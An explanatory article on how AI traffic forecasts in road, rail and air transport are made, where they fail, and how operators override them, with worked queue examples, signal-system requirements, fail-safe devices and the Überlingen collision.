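# Human Override of AI Traffic Prediction in Transport: Design and Safety Assurance

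## How traffic forecasts are made and how they come to affect traffic

Traffic prediction means forecasting conditions on a transport network minutes or hours ahead, such as how many vehicles will pass a point, how long a queue will grow, when a train will reach its next station, or how many aircraft will enter a block of airspace. Road authorities, railways and air traffic services make forecasts because most of their remedies take time to work or must be used early. New signal timings need several minutes to shorten a queue, drivers have to hear about a diversion before they pass the last exit, and an airline can hold a flight at the gate only before it leaves.

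A traffic prediction system is software that forecasts traffic on a network. Much of the newer software learns from past traffic data, which is what operators usually mean by AI. The system's output affects traffic through either recommendations, which take effect only if a person adopts them, or automatic actions, which the system carries out unless a person or another device stops them. A person overrides the system by rejecting, changing or stopping a recommendation or an automatic action. On roads this person is usually an operator in a control centre, and on railways a dispatcher. In aviation it is often a traffic manager, who balances demand against capacity across a network, while a controller keeps aircraft apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended one aviation tool, SMART, nationwide in November 2026.

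### From the road detector to the green light

SCOOT, a signal control system developed in Britain, illustrates each step from measuring traffic to forecasting it and changing the lights. Over 350 towns and cities use the system, according to *SCOOT*, published by its maker, TRL Software. Detectors in the road register vehicles on their way to a junction. According to PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, the software turns these counts into a profile of how the flow rises and falls over one cycle of the lights, then uses the profile to calculate the queue at the stop line. It then computes how to divide the green time between approaches, how long the cycle should be, and how far one junction's green should lag behind its neighbour's. Before each change of lights, it compares the predicted delay if the change comes a few seconds earlier, a few seconds later or on time. The system does all this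 automatically, without anyone approving each step, and its forecast covers little more than the vehicles already approaching.

Researchers are now building controllers that plan further ahead. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*. It takes in the number of stopped vehicles on each lane, their waiting time, and any reported incident. A neural network then predicts the queues across the whole network under a candidate sequence of green phases, and the controller scores that sequence by adding up the predicted queues and a weighted share of the waiting time. Each junction in turn improves its own sequence, given the current plans of the others. The controller applies only the first phase of the chosen plan, then measures the traffic again and repeats the process. Because prediction and the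 choice of phases are part of one calculation, a person who doubts the forecast can't reject it separately and has to intervene in the choice of phases.

An older survey of adaptive signals from the National Academies Press found no hard evidence that systems that act ahead of demand do better than systems that react to it, and warned that model errors can spread across the network and over time. Newer simulations by Nguyen's team suggest that acting ahead can help. On a 21-junction network with incidents, their controller, which plans using a neural network, produced travel times 13% lower than MaxPressure, a well-known control rule, when both had the same upstream measurements. Travel time rose by 31 to 34% when the team kept the planner but replaced the neural network with a conventional traffic model. However, the simulated controller learned of each incident, its location and the number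 of blocked lanes the moment it began, and real control rooms seldom have this information so soon.

Many traffic signals are controlled automatically. London has 6,400 automated signal junctions and pedestrian crossings, according to Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026), and the authority expects that improvements to its control system, FUSION, could reduce delays by up to 14%. Where a single change affects a whole corridor, systems more often recommend changes to operators. Aimsun, a maker of traffic simulation software, describes a scheme in Central Florida in which its system detects an incident, simulates several response plans and ranks them for the operators in the control centre. The effect on traffic also depends on road users. Drivers must stop at a red light, but a diversion sign is only advice, and the operator can't know beforehand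 how many will follow it.

### The main kinds of model

The simplest forecast is a historical average, in which the flow expected at 8.15 on a Tuesday is the mean flow at 8.15 on earlier Tuesdays. It doesn't account for conditions on the day, but it needs no live data, so it is still used as a fallback. SCOOT, for example, can run on stored data when detectors fail.

Statistical time-series models start from the latest measurements instead. A typical one predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few, with weights fitted to past data. The simplest version assumes that nothing will change, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. *RIDE* (2026) is a benchmark built from three years of data on Belgian passenger trains. Models forecast each running train's delay at its next 15 timetable points, about 40 minutes ahead on average. Assuming that every train keeps its current delay gives an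 average error of 97 seconds, compared with 77 seconds for a statistical model made of many small decision trees and 74 for the best neural network.

That best performer was a graph neural network, now a common design in road, rail and air research. It represents the network as points (junctions, stations, trains) joined by links, and computes the forecast for each point partly from the state of its neighbours, so a late train ahead can raise the predicted delay of the train behind. *Deep Learning to Identify the Spatio-Temporal Cascading Effects of Train Delays* (2025) uses this method to forecast knock-on delays over more than 40% of the Dutch passenger network. Time-series foundation models, another recent family, are general-purpose forecasters that can predict a road sensor's readings without training on that road. Researchers have tested them on predicting freeway speeds 15, 30 and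 60 minutes ahead.

Simulation software instead forecasts traffic by moving virtual vehicles through a model of the streets. iMOVE's *Transport predictive solution Stage 1* describes a completed pilot in the centre of Perth that was designed to forecast the next 60 minutes in 15-minute steps, refresh the forecast every five minutes, and check it against events afterwards. A simulation can test a response that nobody has ever used on that network, which a model trained only on past traffic does badly. However, the simulation has to be calibrated so that the virtual streets match the real ones on every kind of day.

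In aviation, the basic forecast is a count of the aircraft due to enter a piece of airspace, which planners compare with its declared capacity (*Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling*, 2026). But ten aircraft in a stream are less work for a controller than ten on crossing paths. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, therefore forecast the number of pairs of aircraft that a controller will have to watch or separate. For every pair of route legs, they multiply the probability that an aircraft will be on the first leg at the chosen time, the same probability for the second leg, and how often two aircraft on those legs needed attention in the past. They then add up the results for all pairs of legs. At 30 and 45 minutes ahead, the forecast's rank correlation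 with the later number of such pairs was 0.68, against about 0.55 for a plain aircraft count. The test covered one sector above London on one day in May 2025, and the later number came from the researchers' own filter, not from controllers' reports of their workload.

### A queue in numbers

Take a motorway exit road, two lanes wide and 200 metres long, that ends at a set of traffic lights. The lights can pass 1,800 vehicles an hour. The system predicts that 1,900 an hour will arrive over the next quarter of an hour. The queue grows by the difference between arrivals and capacity, multiplied by the time:

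(1,900 − 1,800) × 0.25 = 25 vehicles

Based on this forecast, the system or an operator gives the exit road more green time and the cross street less. Suppose the true flow is 10% lower than predicted, at 1,710 vehicles an hour. That is 90 below capacity, so no queue would have formed, and people on the cross street waited longer than they needed to.

*A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) gives 10% as the common upper limit of acceptable error for flow and speed in traffic management. A forecast can meet that limit and still be wrong about whether the queue will grow, which is what the operator needs to know. If 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive, the forecast was less than 6% too high, but the queue does not grow. If the true flow is 10% higher than predicted, at 2,090 vehicles an hour, the queue grows by about 73 vehicles instead of 25.

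A queue is the difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either becomes a large percentage error in the queue. On a road carrying 300 vehicles an hour at three in the morning, the forecast could be off by half without anyone noticing.

### Errors under unusual conditions

Forecasts can be wrong about capacity as well as flow. If a stalled lorry cuts the junction's capacity to 1,200 vehicles an hour while 1,710 an hour are arriving, the queue grows by about 128 vehicles in 15 minutes, even if the flow forecast was perfect. Such events are rare, so they barely change an average taken over months of ordinary traffic.

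Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, showed that a low average error can hide much larger errors in some traffic conditions. They ran three foundation models on data from freeway sensors in congestion-prone locations and sorted the forecasts by the state of the traffic. For forecasts an hour ahead in the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error was about 3 miles per hour overall, but 11 when traffic was entering or leaving congestion. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true speed 90% of the time. During these transitions, the ranges contained it only 55 to 72% of the time, depending on the model.

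This happens because traffic on the edge of breakdown will either keep flowing at about 65 miles per hour or drop below 20. The models forecast speeds between the two, from 30 to 45 miles per hour, which rarely last. Widening the forecast range helps little, because the operator needs to know the probability of each outcome.

Railways show the same pattern. The best model in *RIDE*, a graph neural network, erred by 74 seconds on average, but by 970 seconds, over 16 minutes, for trains whose delay went on to grow by more than ten minutes. A simple rule that assumes delays stay the same erred by 1,260 seconds on those trains, so the model reduced the error by less than a quarter in the cases dispatchers care about most. The rule was more accurate than the model for trains whose delay hardly changed.

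Part of this gap arises because the researchers grouped forecasts by what happened afterwards. A forecaster who rightly gives a breakdown a one-in-ten chance will look wrong every time one occurs. The figures therefore slightly understate how good the models' forecasts are, but they are a fair description of what an operator sees on the screen when a breakdown occurs.

Percentage errors can also mislead because they depend on how long a trip takes. In *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026), the average error was 9.7% over all test cases and 6.5% while a road was blocked. The forecasts had not improved during blockages. Trips took longer, so the same error in seconds was a smaller share of the total. An error of two minutes was 6% of the travel time on the longest route and 33% on the shortest.

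Forecasts fail for different reasons in different unusual conditions. *Arterial Network Traffic State Prediction with Connected Vehicle Data* (2026) found that on city streets, regular past patterns helped little in abnormal traffic and sometimes made the forecast worse. Newer models, which *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) reviews, therefore use reports of the type, place and duration of crashes and road works. But someone has to report a crash first, and at the start nobody knows how long it will last. Storms make air traffic forecasts less reliable because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, the standard tools assume that aircraft follow their filed routes, and in bad weather controllers send them elsewhere. When detectors fail, the usual remedy is to fill the gap with historical data, which is a sound guess on an ordinary day but not during a flood. Intertraffic's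 *Why traffic management will always need humans*, an opinion piece from the trade press, also lists a burst water main during the school run, a power failure across dozens of signals, and a stadium crowd leaving at a bad time because a match overran.

For these reasons, a single accuracy figure is weak evidence about safety, though the models can still be useful. Pang, Sabir and Ashraf (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Understanding and Managing Transportation Behavior in Sustainable Smart Cities*, make the broader point that prediction error alone does not explain how a model supports dispatching or any other decision. Evaluators also need to ask what the operator did with the forecast and what consequences the error had.

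### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts, because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome it predicted. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert, where everyone takes the route predicted to be fastest, which then stops being the fastest.

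Other economists, including Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern that a forecaster could in principle allow for the reaction and publish a figure that comes true once people have responded to it. The exit road shows why an operator may not want such a forecast. Suppose that 1,900 vehicles an hour would arrive if nobody published a forecast, and that one driver goes another way for every two vehicles by which the published forecast exceeds 1,700. If the operator publishes 1,900, then 100 drivers an hour go another way and 1,800 arrive, so the forecast is wrong but no queue grows. The forecast that would come true is about 1,833, because it sends away about 67 drivers an hour, but a queue grows at that volume.

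Drivers who all receive the same information about a jam can also overreact, with more of them leaving the road than the alternative can carry. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) describes this problem and proposes giving drivers different advice, asking some to stay and others to turn off. In laboratory experiments on route choice, this approach came close to the best division of traffic.

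After an operator acts on a forecast, the traffic count may be the same whether the forecast was right or wrong. For example, a system predicts 1,900 vehicles an hour on an exit road, the operator puts up a diversion sign, and the detectors then count 1,710. The forecast may have been right, and the sign diverted 190 vehicles. It is also possible that only 1,710 vehicles were coming all along, so the forecast was wrong and the sign had no effect. Counts on the diversion route can distinguish these cases only if the operator knows how much traffic that route would have carried without the sign.

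The effect can build up over time. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) works through a toy model of a routing system whose settings score best when judged on the traffic its own routing produced. Other settings might serve the city better, but the system never produces the data that would show this.

### Harm through delay and harm through collision

A wrong forecast does harm mainly through where traffic ends up, later and farther away, and seldom by producing a dangerous command directly. Nguyen and colleagues designed a controller that can choose only among the green phases already installed at each junction. Each phase releases only movements that do not conflict, so even a bad prediction cannot give crossing streams a green light together. Railway signalling likewise keeps trains apart regardless of any predictions about delays.

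Delay is the more common result. It usually just lengthens journeys, but it can also lead to deaths. Suppose a system forecasts spare room on a side road that leads to a hospital and diverts traffic there. The queue delays each vehicle by only a few minutes, which is unremarkable in the statistics, but one of the vehicles is an ambulance. A forecast of total delay won't show this risk unless someone has entered into the software which streets emergency crews depend on. Experienced operators often have this kind of local knowledge. Intertraffic gives the examples of residential roads that can't cope with diverted traffic and a diversion route that should never be used when schools let out.

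The same kind of error can lead to a collision. Suppose each vehicle waiting on the exit road described earlier takes up seven metres of lane. The predicted queue of 25 vehicles is then less than 90 metres long in each of the two lanes and fits easily. If the flow is 10% higher than predicted, the queue grows to 73 vehicles and is about 255 metres long in each lane, but the exit road is only 200 metres long. The queue therefore extends onto the motorway, where drivers approach it at 30 metres a second. The forecast showed only a slightly busy junction and a short queue, which seemed to need no action.

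Limited detector coverage makes this worse. Nguyen's team point out that where the marked lanes at a stop line are short, the measurements may cover only those lanes and miss vehicles waiting further back. A controller that minimises the measured queue may then favour plans that hold vehicles in the uncounted stretch, so that the junction appears to improve on screen while the real queue lengthens towards the motorway.

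In aviation, a traffic forecast can contribute to a collision by leaving a controller with too much to watch. A group supervisor uses the forecast to decide, up to 45 minutes ahead, how many controllers will work a piece of airspace, and may put two sectors under one controller when the forecast is light. Henderson and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes can bring together two aircraft that would otherwise never have needed separating. If several such pairs appear at once, the controller has to watch more than the supervisor planned for, even though the forecast may well have had the right total number of aircraft. Reopening the second sector requires a free controller and time for a handover.

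## Forms of override and what controls traffic afterwards

An air traffic supervisor who doubts a forecast of light traffic can override the system by keeping two sectors open, in which case the existing staffing continues. A road traffic operator who sees a queue nearing the motorway can override the signal software by giving the exit road more green time, and the operator's timings then replace the software's.

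An override requires both an output from the system and a human act that rejects, changes or stops it. An engineer who sets a maximum green time months in advance is configuring the system, since there is no output yet to reject. If a signal controller switches to a stored plan after a detector fails, that is not an override either, since no human acted. Unanswered recommendations are harder to classify because the operator may have disagreed or may have been on the telephone. Counting them all as rejections will overstate how often people overrule the software.

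The mildest form of override is declining a recommendation. If a traffic manager turns down a proposed reroute, the flights keep their existing routes and nothing has to be undone. A manager can also edit a proposal, for instance by cutting a 20-minute departure delay to 10. The edited plan may well be better, but the software scored the original, so nobody has estimated the edited plan's effects unless the software runs the forecast again.

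Reversing an automatic action is harder because traffic has already responded to it. When an operator switches off a diversion sign, the drivers who have left the motorway do not come back, and there may now be a queue on the diversion route as well.

An operator can also suspend one function or one area and leave the rest running. With a controller like the one Nguyen and colleagues designed, if someone runs one junction by hand while the software still bases its forecasts on that junction's automatic plan, the forecasts for neighbouring junctions will be wrong too. Switching the whole system off avoids this problem, but the fallback mode (traffic control without the prediction system) then takes over everywhere at once.

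| Form of override | Example | What controls traffic next |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a recommendation | A traffic manager rejects a reroute | The plan already in force |
| Editing a recommendation | A traffic manager halves a proposed delay | The edited plan |
| Reversing an action | An operator switches off a diversion sign | The earlier plan, once traffic has readjusted |
| Suspending one function or area | A signaller stops automatic route setting at one station | A person or stored plan there, the system elsewhere |
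| Switching the system off | A supervisor shuts down a faulty forecasting tool | The fallback mode |

### The options open to controllers and supervisors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for human oversight of AI and applies it to four worked examples, one of which is air traffic control. It defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to make harm less likely and less severe. The software in the air traffic control example forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and proposes ways to avoid them.

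The template gives a controller six options on receiving a recommendation:

- accept it as it stands
- reject it and use their own judgement
- modify it, for example by adjusting one parameter
- check it with a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff
- temporarily disable a function and return to manual procedures, if the risk is severe
- escalate the problem to technical support, or log it for later study

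Gaube and colleagues use "override" only for rejecting a recommendation. The broader definition used here also covers modifying a recommendation and disabling a function. Checking and escalating may lead to an override, but they do not themselves change the system's output.

Checking also takes time, and Gaube and colleagues point out that nobody can park or pause an aircraft in flight. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 240 metres a second, come more than 14 kilometres closer during a 30-second telephone call.

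The template divides authority by role. Controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors, planning controllers coordinate handovers and traffic flow, and supervisors decide whether to activate or deactivate a system. But it also lets both controllers and supervisors disable a malfunctioning system. An air traffic service adopting the template would have to decide which rule applies when a tool fails and the supervisor is away from the desk. Gaube and colleagues themselves list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as one way oversight can fail.

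They also name two preconditions for successful intervention. The person must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The intervention must be available and practical at that moment. An off switch is available but not practical if using it would leave a controller with more aircraft than one person can handle manually.

### Consent, exception and silence

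Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person vetoes the action. The terms come from aviation, where the NASA researcher Charles Billings used them in his work on cockpit automation in the early 1990s. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had already put the two arrangements at adjacent levels of a ten-level scale of automation, with a limited time for the veto.

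The arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. The existing plan then continues under consent, whereas the system's plan takes effect under exception, and either outcome can be dangerous.

The motorway exit road described earlier has room for about 57 waiting vehicles. If 2,090 vehicles an hour arrive and the lights pass 1,800, the queue grows by nearly five vehicles a minute and reaches the motorway in about 12 minutes. If the system correctly recommends more green time while the operator is busy with a crash elsewhere, the queue reaches the motorway under consent because the operator has not approved the change, whereas under exception the extra green time starts without the operator. If the forecast is wrong and only 1,710 vehicles an hour arrive, an unanswered recommendation does no harm under consent, but under exception it makes people on the cross street wait longer unnecessarily.

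A simple calculation helps in choosing between them. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, B the benefit of carrying out a right one, and H the harm of carrying out a wrong one. When nobody responds, it is better on average for the system to act if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, exception does better than consent unless a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. A few seconds of extra green time will usually stay within this limit, but a diversion past a hospital may not, so it makes sense to require consent for some actions and allow exception for others. However, forecasts are worst in unusual conditions, when operators are also busiest and least likely to answer. The average value of p therefore underestimates the chance of error at the times when operators most often fail to respond.

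Some traffic control decisions come too quickly for an operator to consent to each one. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) describes adaptive systems that might compare hundreds of options for the next 60 seconds, carry out only the first five seconds of the best one, and then start again. An operator approving every step at ten junctions would have to make two decisions a second. These systems run by exception, but in practice operators can't veto individual steps and can only choose whether to suspend the system. A scheme like Aimsun's in Central Florida, which ranks response plans for operators to choose from, can run by consent because an incident leaves minutes for the decision.

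Designers sometimes compromise by displaying an action for a fixed period before it takes effect. The period has to be long enough for the operator to notice the message, check it against other evidence and respond. If that takes 45 seconds and the system waits only 30, the operator cannot veto the action in time. The studies of signallers and controllers discussed later address how well people use the time they have.

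### What happens when an operator overrides adaptive signals

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes sample requirements for road authorities buying signal systems. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* covers signals that continually adjust their own timings, and *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* covers the wider control system. FHWA tells authorities to tailor the text to each project, so a particular city's system may work differently from what the documents describe.

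The operator selects a junction or group of junctions and can set it to run a stored timing plan, to flash, or to run "free", meaning each junction responds to its own detectors without coordinating with its neighbours. On an adaptive system, the operator can also stop adaptive control for one group of signals or for the whole system. Under the sample requirements, the operator must confirm each manual command before the software carries it out, and the software records the time of each one. Only one user at a time can control a junction's database, which prevents operators from entering conflicting settings, but an administrator can remove a user with lesser rights.

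The new command's effect then depends on its rank among other commands. FHWA ranks an operator's choice of timing plan above every other way of selecting one, including the daily schedule and automatic selection based on traffic. But a train or an ambulance can still interrupt the plan, which traffic engineers call preemption. *Preemption and Priority* (2022), a set of training slides from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, describes ten ranked inputs to a signal controller, with a higher input always overriding a lower one. The first six are for trains and emergency vehicles, and the last four can serve buses and trams. It makes sense for preemption to override the operator's plan because an operator in a control centre may not know that a train is approaching a level crossing with cars queuing across the track.

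An operator's override can be lost when preemption ends. FHWA's sample requirements for adaptive signals have the system resume adaptive control at that point. Suppose an operator has suspended adaptive control because of a bad forecast, and an ambulance then preempts the signals. If the supplier has followed this requirement literally, the system will restart adaptive control once the ambulance has passed. Buyers should add a requirement that the signals return to whatever was in force before the preemption, including a manual command.

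The override also depends on how the adaptive system controls the lights. According to the National Academies, some systems send new timings to the roadside controller, which then runs them. Others leave the controller's own timings in place but override them with commands to hold a green or force it to end, and the controller can go back to its own timings as soon as those commands stop. If the system sends new timings instead, the last set may still be in the controller after the adaptive software is disconnected, so someone, or some rule, has to restore the stored plan.

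The lights cannot switch to the new plan immediately. The controller has to complete the minimum green, give pedestrians time to finish crossing, and show yellow and then red in all directions before it releases the next movement. If the junction belongs to a coordinated group, its cycle also has to resynchronise with its neighbours, and traffic may flow worse during this transition than under either plan. The National Academies caution that too many changes between plans can harm operations, so an operator who keeps switching back and forth may disrupt traffic more than either plan would.

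Engineers usually prepare the stored plan that takes over for a typical period, such as the weekday morning peak, so it doesn't account for today's crash. Suppose the system forecasts 1,900 vehicles an hour on the exit road and allows enough green time for them. The operator correctly believes that only 1,700 will come and returns the lights to a stored plan that lets 1,600 through. After 15 minutes, 25 vehicles are waiting that the system's plan would have cleared. This is a mistaken override, meaning that the system's output was better than the plan that replaced it, even though the operator was right about the forecast.

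Signals use similar fallbacks when equipment fails and nobody has given a command. FHWA lists two substitutes for a failed detector's data, another detector or stored data from the failed one, and the system switches to them automatically. If too many detectors fail, the adaptive system stops and control passes to the central system or to each controller's own daily schedule. If the connection to one important junction fails, the whole group can revert to local control, because it makes little sense to coordinate the others around a junction that no longer responds. The system also sends an alarm and keeps a permanent record. FHWA leaves blank how many detectors must fail and how soon the alarm must follow, so each authority has to decide how much missing data to tolerate before it stops relying on the forecast.

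A manual command should also have a time limit. FHWA's sample requirements include a start time, an end time and a duration, after which the signals return to the daily schedule. Adaptive control resumes if it is scheduled for that hour. Without a time limit, a plan that an operator set for an afternoon football match could still be running the next morning. But if the operator allows an hour for a crash that takes 90 minutes to clear, the software regains control while the lane is still blocked. A warning a few minutes before the command expires would let the operator extend it.

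### The conflict monitor

A separate device in the roadside cabinet, the conflict monitor, guards against failures of the controller itself. The monitor detects which lamps have power and compares them with a list of movements that may run together. If it detects conflicting greens, it disconnects the lamps from the controller's commands and sets them flashing. The patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor* lists several causes of improper signals, including a malfunctioning controller, faulty switches in the lamp circuits, miswired cabinets and the wrong supply voltage. WSDOT, the transport department of Washington State, has a standard procedure for testing the monitor that comes with each controller cabinet.

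The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on every approach after a malfunction. American drivers treat flashing red as a stop sign, so they stop and take turns. The flashing normally continues until a technician has found the fault.

The conflict monitor is an independent safety limit, meaning a device or rule that blocks dangerous commands whether they come from software or a person. It responds only to the lamps, so it cannot detect a bad plan whose lights are individually correct. For example, a queue can grow back onto a motorway without any conflicting green lights. Flashing red can even cause such a queue, because a busy junction passes far fewer vehicles when every driver has to stop first.

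### Checking a signal change before it happens

A conflict monitor reacts once a wrong light has appeared. Bodagala and Bodagala (2026), in *UCATSC*, designed software that checks a change of lights before making it. They were concerned with drivers who are too close to stop when the light turns yellow but too far away to get through before the other side gets green. Once yellow has begun, the controller can't take it back. The distance a driver needs to stop is:

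stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second, and the driver reacts in one second and brakes comfortably, slowing by 3 metres a second every second. The car needs 52.5 metres to stop. With three seconds of yellow and one second of red in all directions, it can travel 60 metres before the cross traffic starts. If the junction is 20 metres across, a driver more than 40 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow cannot clear it in time. A driver between 40 and 52.5 metres away, in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, can neither stop comfortably nor get through.

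The software uses cameras, which can miss vehicles or misjudge their speed. For each traffic movement, it estimates the queue, the arrival rate and the time since the last green. Every second, it simulates the next 30 seconds for each legal action. It estimates the chance of catching a driver in the dilemma zone from 512 random samples of possible speeds and distances, and rules out starting yellow if that chance exceeds 5%. It also rules out actions that would leave any movement waiting more than 120 seconds for a green. From the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the shortest predicted queues.

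Bodagala and Bodagala tested the design mainly in a traffic simulator, on a single four-way junction and a row of three. In the eight main scenarios, the design produced no dilemma-zone violations, compared with 1.61 per 1,000 for the MaxPressure control rule and 1.24 for the same software without the safety check. The check added almost no delay, raising the average from 14.86 to 14.88 seconds per vehicle. A fixed timing plan also had no violations, but its average delay was 19.16 seconds.

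In a test with heavy traffic on the main road and little on the side road, the longest wait for a side-road green was 64 seconds with the full software. When the researchers removed the waiting limit and the maximum green time, the longest wait rose to about 31 minutes, even though every change of lights was legal.

They also added the safety check to a controller that had learned its timings by trial and error. This removed the controller's dilemma-zone violations, but average delay was still about 138 seconds per vehicle, slightly higher than without the check, compared with 18 seconds for the full design. A safety check can block a dangerous signal change requested by software or a person, but it can't correct a poor timing plan.

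The results are encouraging for this narrow purpose, but they come from favourable conditions. The software estimated its risks using the same description of camera errors that the researchers used to simulate them, so it started with accurate information about how unreliable its cameras were. A real camera facing low sun might fail in a way nobody had described. The guarantee on waiting times also holds only when at least one legal action satisfies the limit. If a steady stream of fast cars makes it unsafe to start yellow when the wait on the side road reaches its 120-second limit, the two limits conflict, and someone has to decide beforehand which takes priority. The researchers also built a small physical test with cameras, which they present as showing that the method is feasible, not that it is safe on real roads.

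The design in its present form is not an independent safety limit, because the check runs inside the controller and relies on the same estimates as the plan. One camera fault could make both wrong. The check also covers only the software's choices. To cover an operator's commands, it would have to sit between the lights and everything that can control them. How to prove that two protections are separate is a matter for the safety case.

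### Automatic route setting on railways

On railways, an independent safety check limits what automatic route setting can do. This software uses the timetable and train positions to choose a route for each approaching train and to set the order when two trains need the same junction. It then sends a request to the interlocking, the equipment that controls the points and signals. The interlocking checks that the track is clear and that no other route conflicts with the request. If the route is safe, it moves the points, locks them, and only then allows the signal to clear.

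A signaller who disagrees with the software can inhibit it for one train, one signal or a whole area, depending on the installation, and then request routes by hand. These requests go to the same interlocking as the software's, and it blocks unsafe routes from either source. The interlocking doesn't check whether the order of trains is sensible, so the signaller or the software can still safely hold an express behind a stopping train for 20 minutes.

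An override causes the least delay before the software has set the route. If the signaller cancels a route in front of an approaching train, the signal returns to red at once, but the interlocking keeps the points locked until the train has stopped or a timer has run out, often after a couple of minutes. This prevents the points from moving under a train that was too close to stop. Changing the order of two trains at this stage therefore delays both by minutes. The signaller should also inhibit the software before cancelling the route, because the software might otherwise request the same route again.

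If the signaller inhibits automatic route setting and then does nothing, trains stop at red signals, which causes delay but keeps them apart. The protection is weaker when the signalling itself fails. The signaller may then authorise a driver to pass a red signal at low speed, and safety depends on both following the procedure and understanding each other, because the interlocking no longer protects against their mistakes.

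### Air traffic without a forecast

Aircraft in flight can't stop at a red signal, so air traffic services have to leave more spare capacity in the plan when they lose a forecast. Suppose a sector can handle 40 aircraft an hour. If planners know from experience that the forecast is rarely more than four aircraft too low, they can plan for 36. If they lose the forecast and their own estimates can be ten too low, they should plan for 30, even though the controllers can still handle 40.

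Traffic managers begin with flights that have not yet left. They can stop departures to an affected area, set a minimum interval between take-offs, or require more distance between aircraft entering a sector. They also telephone airports and neighbouring centres for information that normally arrives automatically. Meanwhile, controllers use radar and radio to separate the aircraft already flying.

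On 3 April 2018, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had a failure in the system that compares expected flights with capacity. Its contingency plan cut network capacity by about 10% and set fixed departure intervals at major airports. EUROCONTROL expected 29,500 flights that day and warned that about half could face delays. The failure did not affect the control of aircraft in the air.

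Stored data can keep a service running for a limited time after an automatic system fails. When the British air traffic service NATS lost automatic processing of flight plans on 28 August 2023, it had about four hours of data in reserve. Engineers did not fix the fault in that time, so staff entered plans by hand and NATS restricted the number of flights. Once the forecast returns, traffic managers have to raise the permitted flow in steps, because releasing every delayed flight at once would create the kind of peak that the restriction was meant to prevent.

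### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows what can happen when a person and an automatic system give opposite instructions and the rules do not settle which takes priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft have it, the systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

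The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS alerts directed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what either TCAS alert was. Both aircraft descended and collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

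The control centre was in a fallback mode that night because of maintenance work, and the radar system ran without the visual warning that would normally have shown the conflict on the controller's screen. The main telephone lines were out of service, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. The German investigators found that the conflict had been noticed too late and that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had to decide for themselves, in less than a minute, whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

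In late 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. They tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller then stops trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

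TCAS has priority for reasons specific to the last seconds before a collision. It measures the other aircraft directly and more often than the controller's radar did, and it coordinates the instructions it gives to the two crews. A crew that does the opposite of its instruction moves into the space that the other crew has just been told to use. The rule still depends on pilots obeying it, because TCAS on these aircraft could not fly the manoeuvre itself. A later version of the software is therefore better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft fails to comply.

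None of these reasons applies to a traffic forecast for the next half hour. The forecast is based on filed routes and expected departure times, and a traffic manager may know that a storm has made both out of date. The manager also has time to telephone someone and ask.

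## When a person has good reason to overrule a forecast

A traffic manager who telephones an airport about a doubtful forecast might learn that the forecast's weather feed stopped an hour ago, or that nobody has entered a runway closure in the software. The forecast might also be right, but the proposed delays would fall on the flights least able to absorb them. These are all reasons to override the system, but each requires different evidence.

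### When the system has failed

A system failure is the easiest reason for overruling a forecast to establish, because the operator only has to know that the software is working from bad data, not what traffic will do. If a detector reports no vehicles while a camera shows a full lane, the detector is broken. Without a camera, the operator can compare neighbouring detectors. Suppose one counts 400 vehicles in 15 minutes and the next, with no turnings in between, counts 90. Either a queue is forming between them or one of them is faulty. A queue of 310 vehicles would stretch back about a kilometre on a two-lane road, so the operator could call a patrol car to find out whether there is one.

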